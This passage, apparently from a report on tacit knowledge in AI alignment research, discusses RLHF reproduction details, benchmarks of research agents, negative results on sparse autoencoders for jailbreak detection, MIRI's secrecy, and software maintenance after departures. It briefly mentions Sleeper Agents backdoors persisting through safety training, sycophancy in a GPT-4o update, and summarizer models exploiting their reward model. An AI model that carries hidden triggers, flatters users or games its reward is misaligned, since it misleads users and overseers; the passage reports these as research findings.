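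Huang and four others had just catalogued such details for PPO. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists those a programmer needs to match to get OpenAI's results across a range of tasks. The group first had to decide which results to aim for, because OpenAI had rewritten its code several times. On the Atari game Breakout, the original paper reported a score of about 275, OpenAI's documentation for a later version gave 114, and the last version, from January 2020, scored 409 when Huang's group ran it. The code also played as many games in parallel as the computer had processors, so the same program could train differently on two machines. The group thought this strange and used eight, the number in the original paper.

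One item on the list is a small piece of code that presses the fire button at the start of games that would otherwise stand still. Huang's group found no publication that describes it. According to an online discussion they cite, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from. The two companies kept the trick after forgetting its origin because anyone who reads the code can see what it does.

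*Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, compared PPO with its predecessor and found that most of PPO's advantage came from refinements that appeared only in the code or that the developers had described as minor. These refinements mattered more than clipping, the idea that made PPO famous, which limits how much each update can change the model. A group that relied on the original paper might have spent a year improving the clipping, so knowing such details also helps researchers choose what to study.

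### Details that changed the outcome

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A special token marks the end of a text. To train on texts of different lengths at once, programmers fill up the shorter ones with padding, and many use the end token as padding. The training software ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end token, and the model doesn't learn to stop. Huang and colleagues report that such a model often keeps producing summary text indefinitely. They used a separate padding token, and their models learned to stop.

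The end marker also matters when the reward model scores a summary, because the model learns to give a meaningful score only at that marker. Its scores elsewhere are almost always negative and mean nothing, so a summary without an end marker has no valid score. Because OpenAI's released model always stopped within 48 tokens, Huang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had given every unfinished summary a fixed score of −1. OpenAI's researchers had described a similar rule in 2019, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm that they had used it again.

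The most surprising detail was in the optimizer, which had also mattered in the attempt to rebuild the Sleeper Agents setup. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes an attempt to match OpenAI's 2019 results. OpenAI had used an optimizer called Adam from the software library TensorFlow, and the reproducers used Adam from another library, PyTorch. Adam divides each adjustment to the model by an estimate of how large recent ones have been. It adds a tiny number, ε, so that it never divides by almost zero. TensorFlow adds the same ε throughout training, whereas PyTorch's formula in effect adds:

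ε × √(1 − β₂^t)

Here t is the number of updates so far, and β₂ is a setting, usually 0.999. PyTorch therefore adds about 3% of ε at the first update, 31% at the hundredth and 80% at the thousandth. This makes the denominator smaller, so the PyTorch version makes larger changes to the model early on.

The reproducers fed both versions the same recorded data from OpenAI's code. After two passes of training, the model trained with PyTorch's Adam had drifted about six times as far as the original. When they implemented TensorFlow's formula themselves, the drift matched the original to within 1%. Both libraries use the name Adam for the algorithm and ε for the setting, so a researcher who had copied every published number would still have got a different result.

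These details fit several of the five kinds of knowledge that Collins distinguished in the sapphire study.

| Detail | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed score for unfinished summaries | Concealed, probably for lack of space | OpenAI's researchers had described a similar rule a year earlier |
| A separate padding token | Mismatched salience | OpenAI's programmers already used one and had little reason to warn people who didn't |
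| What a healthy training run looks like | Ostensive | A plotted curve conveys it better than a description |
| The formula inside Adam | Unrecognized | OpenAI's programmers could use their library's version without knowing that another differed |

Uncognized knowledge is knowledge that people can use without knowing how they do it. The table contains none, because a list of details can contain only what somebody managed to put into words.

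The optimizer resembles the impurity in Fogbank. The setting that mattered was in the equipment, and someone who left OpenAI in 2020 could not have warned a successor about it. Changing the equipment exposed the difference, as it did at the new Fogbank plant. But the people reproducing the work could still run the old process and compare the two step by step, which the warhead engineers could not do.

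Even that was difficult by 2023, because OpenAI had lost part of its data and its code ran only on eight graphics processors of a particular type, which Amazon rented out as a single machine for about $31 an hour.

### Bug or finding?

When a result looks odd, a researcher has to decide whether to investigate the model or the code. OpenAI's summary data records how confident each person was in choosing between two summaries, on a scale from 1 to 9. Huang and colleagues expected their reward models to predict confident choices best. The largest model predicted 77% of choices correctly where the recorded confidence was 9, but 80% where it was 1. They called the result interesting but could not explain it.

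Their own figures suggest that 1 meant a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other. Accuracy was lowest in the middle of the scale, at 58% to 59%, and rose towards both ends, and the table has no entry for 5. If so, the people who predicted well at 1 were confident all along. Somebody who had worked with OpenAI's labellers could presumably confirm or reject this quickly. Once the person who ran the data collection leaves, a team can no longer answer this sort of question easily.

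Failures to reproduce a result are hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in 2019 that its summarization models became "smart copiers", which pick out and copy useful sentences. Researchers at Hugging Face had trouble reproducing this behaviour. Their models' reward rose, but the summaries were poor. The cause could have been the replacement data, a remaining bug or a fragile original result. Each run took almost four days and would have cost nearly $3,000, so they stopped and did not claim to have tested the result. An experienced researcher might have guessed the cause better, but would still have needed more runs to check it.

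### When the score stops measuring quality

Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. Two runs of their smallest model, which had one billion parameters, drifted very far from the starting model, reaching KL values of around 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty took 2.5 and about 4.3 points off their totals. The reward model's scores more than made up for this, so these two runs beat the others on the training objective.

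The summaries had in fact become terrible. When the group read some of them, they found long strings of words run together without spaces. With GPT-3.5 as an independent judge, the summaries beat human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for summaries from the best large model, which had 6.9 billion parameters.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Anyone who read a few of the summaries would have noticed the problem, but a researcher who looked only at the reward plot would have thought the training had gone well.

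The independent judge, GPT-3.5, also needed checking because it tended to favor longer summaries, and the PPO models tended to write longer summaries than models that had been through only the first step. The group compared summaries of similar length, and the PPO models still did better. Length was therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though the group couldn't tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased toward length.

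The smallest reward model agreed with people's choices about 63% of the time, but with GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. A researcher who found this would have to decide which set of choices to trust before drawing any conclusion from the scores.

A team can put checks like "read twenty outputs" and "compare outputs of equal length" on a checklist, and both would have caught real problems here. But a checklist covers only failures that somebody has met before. The testers who felt that OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was slightly off had noticed something the company had no test for.

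### What has become routine

Researchers no longer need to do most of this investigation to run RLHF at this scale. The free libraries Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL include close copies of OpenAI's last version of PPO, and both score about 400 on Breakout. Hugging Face maintains TRL, a library for training language models from human preferences. Researchers can also avoid PPO by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

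The libraries have packaged the procedure, as Collins expected would happen with sapphire measurement, so a newcomer can run a standard method without knowing the reasons for its settings. This protects a team when someone who knew the settings leaves, as long as the standard method suits the problem.

Researchers still have to choose between methods. Huang and colleagues found that DPO predicted people's choices less accurately than ordinary reward models did, at all three model sizes and from all four starting points. They suggested several reasons but did not establish which was right.

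### How much can an agent rebuild from a paper?

Another way to find out how much a paper conveys is to have someone reproduce its results with little else to go on. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) set AI agents this task with 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. For each paper, the agents had to write the code from scratch, run the experiments and match the results. They could browse the internet, but not look at the original code or anyone else's replication.

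The team at OpenAI broke each paper's results into small requirements, 8,316 in all, with help from one of the paper's authors. Some requirements concern whether the code is right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. An AI judge marks each requirement as met or not, and the score is a weighted average of these marks.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and four other models scored under 10%. The team also recruited people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

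The agent led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook it after about a day. Writing code was also easier for the agent than getting the right results. In a version of the test that kept o1 working until time ran out, o1 scored 43.4% on the code alone and 24.4% on the full task.

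These scores don't show what share of the necessary knowledge is in a paper. The people might have scored higher with another month, and even the original code would not have scored 100%, because it was often incomplete or contained bugs. The models are also long out of date, as Anthropic's automated alignment experiment of August 2026 shows.

The team's preparation of the papers is better evidence of what papers leave out. The team excluded any paper that lacked enough detail for a reader to reproduce the results. Even so, it gave the agents an addendum to each remaining paper, with clarifications from the original authors. Some clarifications only ruled parts of a paper out of scope, but others answered questions the paper had left open. An agent without the addendum would be in the same position as a successor who cannot reach the person who left. Running the same agents with and without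 the addendum would measure what the papers lack better than the overall scores do.

The selection also left out much of what alignment teams do. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that depended on closed models, needed more than one machine or required people to label data. The last criterion would probably have excluded OpenAI's own summarization paper.

The full test is slow and expensive, so later researchers have often had reason to test less. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small selection of papers and graded only the code for this reason. For o1, code scores correlated only weakly with full scores (0.48). An agent that does well on the code-only test may still be unable to tell that a run has gone wrong.

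### Can agents supply the judgement?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, comes closer to testing judgement. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from unpublished research, so they had no finished paper to copy. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases studied. A check with a different model on one of the cases had much the same outcome.

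The result rests on only two cases, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. But it suggests that a team could lose something important when a researcher leaves, even if agents took over all of that person's programming.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that language models learn from published work, which seldom records how an experienced researcher recognizes a result that looks too clean. They cite a simulation in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. They also argue that people still choose the problems before an agent begins, and that AI may be affecting those choices. In a study of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many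 papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so the difference in output doesn't show that AI caused it.

Their argument is about natural science, where testing a new material can take months. They accept that mathematics is different, because software can check a proof within seconds. Alignment research is in between, since an experiment may finish overnight but the researcher often has no definitive test of what it showed. An agent that runs thousands of experiments could also learn things that nobody has published, so gaps in the literature need not limit it permanently.

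### How researchers say they learn it

Researchers who describe how they acquired their judgement mostly credit practice and other people. In *My research process* and related posts from 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has mentored many newcomers, compares learning research taste to training a neural network. A researcher makes a decision, sees how it turns out and adjusts. Researchers may find out within an hour whether they chose the right plot, but may need months to find out whether they chose a good research problem, so they get far fewer chances to learn from choosing problems.

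Nanda thinks a good mentor helps people learn faster. He suggests that newcomers predict what their mentor will say and ask for the reasons when they guess wrong. This could bring out knowledge the mentor wouldn't have thought to offer, because a wrong guess shows both of them where their views differ. Checkhov's correct predictions had won over the Glasgow physicists in a similar way.

Mentoring programmes try to arrange such contact for people outside the large teams. MATS, the best known in alignment, pairs newcomers with established researchers for a period of full-time research. Participants can bring a puzzling result from their own experiment to someone who has seen similar ones, which a reader of a paper cannot do. They can also learn from the mistakes of the other newcomers they work alongside.

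All of this evidence is testimony. Nanda cannot know how he would have done without colleagues, and MATS selects people who might have done well anyway. Their accounts agree with the laser study, in which nobody succeeded from written sources alone, but alignment newcomers have working code to experiment with, which the laser builders lacked.

### When old intuitions mislead

Some judgement may be worth losing, because alignment researchers' intuitions come from experience with models that their employers no longer use. A newcomer without that experience might be quicker to see how a new model differs from earlier ones.

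The work on RLHF provides some support for this view. Hugging Face's reproducers found that the two versions of Adam gave roughly similar results on the smallest GPT-2 model, but PyTorch's version caused much bigger swings on the largest. A researcher who concluded from the small model that the choice of library didn't matter would have been wrong about the large one. Someone who had trained only the billion-parameter summarizers might have made the opposite error and concluded that PPO readily ruins a model, but the larger models improved without the same collapse.

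Teams can also preserve habits that never helped. OpenAI's version of PPO limits how quickly one of its internal estimates can change. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, one later study found no evidence that this improves performance, and another suggested that it makes performance worse. Huang's group copied the limit anyway to reproduce the original exactly. A researcher who inherits the code may keep the limit only because it is already there.

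These examples mostly concern particular settings, but the habits that exposed the problems, such as reading the outputs and repeating a run from several starting points, are useful with any model. A team can't choose to lose only the outdated part of what a departing colleague knows. To remove a setting safely, it may even need someone with the old experience to explain why the setting is there. The case for losing judgement is strongest when people cling to beliefs about old models that they haven't retested, but a team can correct those beliefs by rerunning the old experiments on new models, without anyone leaving.

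### How easily a team could lose it

Researchers write down part of their judgement. Code records the settings they chose, and the RLHF lists show that a patient group can explain many of those settings afterwards. Researchers much less often record the alternatives they rejected or what made them suspicious of a result, and some could not say if asked.

Fewer people have the more specific kinds of judgement. Thousands have probably now trained a model with RLHF, so a team that loses one of them can hire another. Far fewer know how a company's newest model usually behaves in training, or what its labellers meant by a label of 1, and some details may be known to only one person.

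A researcher who changes jobs immediately brings the general part of this know-how to the new employer. The part specific to the old employer's models is of little use elsewhere and goes out of date, so if nobody else has it, it may soon be useless to everyone.

Teams are also slow to notice that they have lost this judgement, because a model that exploits its reward still produces a rising reward curve. The people reproducing OpenAI's results found the difference between the two versions of Adam only because they could compare their numbers with the originals. A team without such a record from before a colleague left cannot easily tell whether its results have become less reliable.

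## Failed approaches: knowing what did not work and why

Part of a researcher's judgement comes from failed experiments. Someone who spent three months learning that a method works no better than a simple one could save the next person most of that time by telling them. But researchers write up far fewer of these negative results than successes.

### Why failures go unrecorded

Journals and conferences prefer papers about methods that work, and employers and funders judge researchers largely by their papers. A researcher whose method has failed therefore has reason to start on another idea rather than spend weeks on a paper that reviewers may find uninteresting. People also tend to leave failing projects before anyone has run the last few experiments that would show what went wrong.

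Blame is another reason failures go unreported. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organizations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concludes that many failures go unreported as a result. Research teams probably tolerate failed experiments better than most businesses tolerate failed products, but a researcher hoping for promotion may still avoid discussing them.

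A failure is also harder to report usefully than a success. A success shows that a method can work, but a failure shows only that it didn't work in one setup, so readers need to know which model and data the researchers used, how hard they tried and why they stopped. A newcomer may hear "we tried that" from a team that spent an afternoon on a small model or from one that spent a year on a large model.

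### Lessons from rocket launches

Some evidence suggests that organizations remember their failures better than their successes. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit. Their data covered 4,663 launches by 36 organizations between 1957 and 2004, and 443 of the launches failed, according to Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), a blog post about the research. Madsen and Desai concluded that the organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

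Madsen and Desai related the outcome of each launch to the organization's record up to that point. In simplified form, the model is:

chance of failure = α + β₁S + β₂F

S is the number of earlier successes, F is the number of earlier failures, and α is a constant. If β₂ is negative, each earlier failure makes another failure less likely, which looks like learning.

Bennett and Snyder found a serious problem with this type of model. They generated records of 1,000 events in which every event had a 1% chance of failing, whatever had happened before, so there was no learning to detect. In their worked example, the model still estimated that each past failure cut the risk of another by about three percentage points, a statistically significant effect. When they repeated the exercise with 1,000 random data sets, most gave falsely significant results.

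The main cause is the way the model counts past successes and failures. Every launch between an organization's second failure and its third is a success, so the third failure comes when the count of successes since the second is highest. The same is true between any other two consecutive failures. The model therefore estimates that successes raise the risk and, to offset this, that past failures lower it.

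Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the rocket data, and they accept that other variables in a model can weaken the effect. When they studied liver transplants with a different method, looking at the next few operations after each failure, they found little evidence of learning. Rocket engineers surely learn from explosions, and *Actually, we need more successful failures*, in The Space Review, notes that many launch procedures come directly from past failures. But the statistical claim that failure teaches more than success is weak, and the claim about slower forgetting is presumably weak too if it rests on the same counts.

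Even if both claims are right, they may not apply to research, because nobody investigates an alignment method that merely did no better than the old one. Launch failures, by contrast, are "high profile and hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that after NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months.

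A drug company may drop a compound quietly in the laboratory or lose it publicly in a late trial. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) found that, among failures, only late-stage ones improved later development, and that successes helped more. Companies may ignore their early failures, or early failures may contain less to learn. Either way, most failed alignment experiments are more like the compound dropped in the laboratory. According to Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen recommends learning from smaller and cheaper mistakes, but his rocket data cannot show that organizations do so.

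### Google DeepMind's result on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an unusually full account of a failure. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, like many others in the field, had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, and they wanted to know whether these could do anything useful that simpler methods could not.

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as a weighted sum of fixed patterns:

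x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

An autoencoder learns thousands of patterns (d), but training pushes most of their weights (f) to zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hope each pattern, or feature, stands for a single concept that a person can recognize. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so it is hard to tell how well an autoencoder has worked.

The team therefore chose the task of detecting requests for something harmful, including those disguised with a jailbreak, because they could check the answers. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It calculates a score, w·x + b, from the model's activations x, and learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, but thought the autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar ones, because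 a classifier that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental quirks of the training data.

They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those that quoted a harmful request but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters.

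On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe had a 99.9% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

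The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such quirks before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the test was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team thought it could have found the quirks in other ways, given more time.

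Smith and colleagues were unsure why the autoencoders lost the comparison. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly. The team was no longer confident that even a perfect autoencoder should have won.

The team called its result with autoencoders disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. However, other groups had found similar problems at about the same time, and there were few convincing successes. The team gave autoencoder research lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. It kept using autoencoders for exploratory work and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

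The post is much more useful than "we tried that". The table shows how someone who wanted to try again could use the post's details.

| What the team recorded | What a later team could do |
|---|---|
| The model was Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, and the probes read its 20th layer | Repeat the test on a stronger model |
| Further training on chat data closed about half the gap | Start with autoencoders trained this way |
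| Adding the probes' own refusal prompts to that training made no significant difference | Skip this step |
| A linear probe did worse when it read the autoencoder's approximation instead of x | Look for what the autoencoder leaves out |
| The team would return if someone made significant progress on the tool's main flaws | Know when a new attempt is worthwhile |

Other researchers have mostly confirmed the result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simple methods on many data sets and found that the autoencoders did worse on average, even where data were scarce or mislabelled. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind post, so the two results are not fully independent. Researchers at Anthropic, however, found that autoencoders were slightly better at detecting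 the misuse of biology when the classifier could use the whole prompt instead of one position in it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test of four leading types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This suggests that an autoencoder can reproduce a model's activity fairly well and still miss most of the concepts behind it.

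### What MIRI kept to itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley and one of the oldest organizations in the field, took the opposite approach to publication. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than models trained by gradient descent, the method behind today's neural networks. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

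Nate Soares, who led the institute, gave several reasons. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he thought few outsiders would benefit from them. An insight into alignment might also help other people build more powerful AI. His researchers had noticed that they held back from some ideas for this reason, and they thought more freely in meetings where everyone knew the discussion would stay private.

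Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, would get less feedback, and could no longer speed up other people's work by sharing insights. He did not discuss what outsiders would lose if the research failed.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new projects.

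This announcement was candid and contained more than most organizations publish about a failure. But it is of little use to someone with a similar idea, because it doesn't describe what MIRI built or where it got stuck. The public knows that the project looked for an alternative to gradient descent and that its engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell. If MIRI had published the work, Soares might still not have learned why the project failed, but other people could have looked for the reason.

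Later comments add little technical detail. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a sceptical reader asked which projects had failed and what they showed. An employee replied that a big research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". He found it hard to generalize from such projects, and the lessons he offered were about management. For example, he said that a project needs someone with a clear vision for it, and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones.

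Secrecy can also hide failures from the people working on them. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a small MIRI team that Kwa joined in 2022, after the earlier project had ended. The team would take up a problem, decide after days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. Kwa felt they learned very little from this. Soares, who mentored the team, did not tell them most of his ideas. Before sharing a thought, team members had to work out whether it came from his ideas, which discouraged them from sharing anything.

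When the team did describe its work to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Part of the work involved symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules for a system to reason with. Kwa had the impression that most such efforts had failed, but he never found out why. This is his own account of a frustrating year, and he also blamed the team's inexperience, so secrecy was probably only one of several causes.

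MIRI (2024) still supports some alignment research, but its main focus is now informing policymakers and the public, because it believes that research has gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster. As its former researchers move on, fewer people will have a reason to remember how the 2017 project went wrong.

### Where researchers publish negative results

Researchers can report failures in several outlets. Machine learning conferences have hosted workshops for them, including a series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". Main conferences also accept some negative results. Both of the papers that cast doubt on sparse autoencoders appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one in 2025 and the other in 2026.

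Alignment researchers also use informal posts, which take less work than a paper. Google DeepMind published its autoencoder result as one of a set of short notes that the team didn't think suitable for a paper. An earlier set included replications and negative results alongside promising first steps, and in it the team credited Anthropic's monthly research updates with the idea of publishing such notes.

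Informal posts let researchers report a result early, but early results can be wrong. Before their paper, Kantamneni and Engels had posted more favourable findings about autoencoders. After more rigorous tests, they wrote a second post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which begins by calling the new results substantially more negative. A reader who saw only the first post would have overestimated the tool.

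These examples show that people use the outlets, but not what share of failures they report. In early 2025, after well over a year of intense interest in sparse autoencoders, Kantamneni and colleagues noted that few published studies had found the tool unhelpful for practical tasks. Some researchers may have left such findings unpublished. Others had probably never checked whether the tool helped, since most studies at the time judged autoencoders by how well they reproduced a model's activity.

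Publicly reported failures are also unlikely to be typical. A well-known team that reports negative results about a popular method will find plenty of readers, and DeepMind's researchers had secure positions when they did so. A newcomer whose unknown method has failed has much less to gain from reporting it.

### When a remembered failure misleads

A team can remember a failure for too long. Many ideas in AI fail because the models of the time are too weak, and a researcher who remembers the failure may discourage colleagues from trying again after the models have improved. If that researcher leaves, somebody who has never heard of the failure may try the idea and succeed.

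Some groups tried to reproduce the Sleeper Agents result with smaller models and failed. Hubinger's team had found that the hidden behaviour was most persistent in its largest models. If one of these groups remembered only that safety training removes hidden behaviour, it would have no reason to repeat the experiment on a larger model, where the result might be different.

Neural networks once looked like a failed approach. By 2008 they had disappointed researchers more than once, and Yudkowsky, like most AI researchers, thought they had little potential. He later acknowledged that this was a mistake.

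MIRI's project may also be worth a second attempt. If it failed because the theory was wrong, better tools will not help. If the difficulty was in building the software, AI agents could now do much of the programming, and a new attempt would cost far less than the first did in 2018. Outsiders cannot tell which it was, and Soares himself was unsure.

But forgetting is a poor remedy, because a team that has forgotten all its failures will repeat the hopeless ones as readily as the promising ones and take just as many months to find out which is which. A good record of why something failed helps a team decide when to retry it. For example, a stronger language model would not by itself fix an autoencoder that misses most of the known features in artificial data, so that failure is less likely to go out of date than one caused by a weak model. Smith and colleagues also note that a test like theirs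 can measure future progress even if the autoencoders do worse than the alternatives. Anyone who improves the tool can rerun the test instead of relying on the team's opinion from 2025.

### What remains after the researcher leaves

Teams write less about failed approaches than about almost any other part of their work, and they often leave out the conditions under which an approach failed. AI agents that log their runs may change this, but a log of a failed run may not show why it failed.

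Usually only the one or two people who ran the experiments know in detail what was tried and why it failed. Their colleagues may remember for years that it failed, but if those one or two people leave, the team can lose the details that made the negative result useful. The team may not notice the loss, because it can still answer "we tried that" when somebody asks.

When researchers leave, their knowledge of why an approach failed goes with them. They can use it to avoid the same mistakes at a new employer, even where confidentiality terms forbid them from explaining it to new colleagues.

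A team that has forgotten a failed approach may discover this when someone tries it again, but only if a person who remembers the first attempt is still around. If the team remembers that the approach failed but not why, it is even less likely to notice what it has forgotten, because nobody runs the experiment that could show the conclusion was wrong.

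## Internal tools: when the code stays and its authors go

An alignment team's internal tools include the programs that train and test its models and the ones that researchers use to look inside them. This code normally stays with the employer when its author leaves, and colleagues can keep running it for years. But they may be unable to repair or change it, or to tell when its output is wrong.

### Naur's argument

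In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

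Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code in a programming language into instructions for a computer. One group had written one that worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and a contract entitling them to the first group's advice.

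The second group sent the first its plans for the new features. In several major cases, the plans did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Instead, the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

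With this help, the second group built a good compiler. Other programmers later took it over without the first group's guidance. About ten years later, a member of the first group learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that so many additions had made it useless.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain three things that someone could not explain from reading the documents: how each part of the program relates to the real task, why each part is as it is, and how best to change the program when the task changes. To make a good change, the programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could reduce this to rules, just as nobody could write rules for recognizing a face, an example Polanyi also used.

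Naur therefore described a program as alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. A new team can revive the program by rebuilding its theory, but Naur considered doing this from documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

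Naur's evidence was the compiler and one other case, a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The customers' programmers had full documentation but regularly ran into problems that the producer's specialists, who had worked on the system for years, could easily solve. Two anecdotes can show that good documentation is sometimes not enough, but they can't show that it is never enough. The word "impossible" comes from Naur's definition of a theory rather than from his cases. The people who reproduced OpenAI's early RLHF work recovered the reasons for many of its settings from code and papers, though it took a great deal of work and left some questions open.

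His advice to start afresh also suits a compiler better than a research tool. A new compiler only has to translate programs correctly, while a new evaluation tool also has to give results the team can compare with its old ones. Small differences between the tools can make the comparison impossible.

### Do departures lead to defects?

If Naur is right, software should tend to get worse after its programmers leave. In 2010, Audris Mockus tested this on a large project at Avaya, a telecommunications company, by relating organizational changes to customer-reported defects. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011), a summary of the results, reports that recent departures were associated with more defects but arrivals were not, perhaps because newcomers start with simple tasks. Code complexity mattered most, but the organizational measures still accounted for over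 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) found the opposite in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, a replication on Google's Chrome browser. They used a similar model. After allowing for the number of people who shared each part of the code, they found fewer defects in parts that more developers had left, and also in parts that more developers had joined. They had not expected this.

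Avaya was laying off many people and experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome's team was growing fast. Someone who leaves a growing team probably has colleagues who can take over, while someone who has just been laid off has little reason to help with the handover. Neither study can show that departures caused the change in defects, because people may also be quicker to leave code that already has problems.

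### How few people a project depends on

A project's truck factor, the number of departures that would stall it, is a rough count of how many people have its theory. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked it out for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They first gave each developer a score for each file:

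score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

If one developer creates a file and makes ten changes to it, and a colleague makes five, the creator scores about 5.5 and the colleague 3.3. Because the colleague's score is 61% of the creator's, the creator counts as the sole author. The colleague would need nine changes to count as a second author.

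The method then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. It was one for 34% of the projects and two for another 31%. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

These figures depend heavily on which files a researcher counts. Homebrew, a program for installing other software, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of short installation recipes included and 2 without them. Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether their project would be in trouble without its main authors. The answer was yes for 24 projects, partly for 6 and no for 27. Most who answered no said somebody else could take over.

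A later study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), measured how often new developers take over after a project's main developers leave. It followed 1,932 popular projects and counted developers as gone if they had contributed nothing for a year. All the main developers had left at some point in 315 projects (16%). New main developers took over 128 of these (41%), in most cases a single person. Of the projects that recovered, 64% did so within a year.

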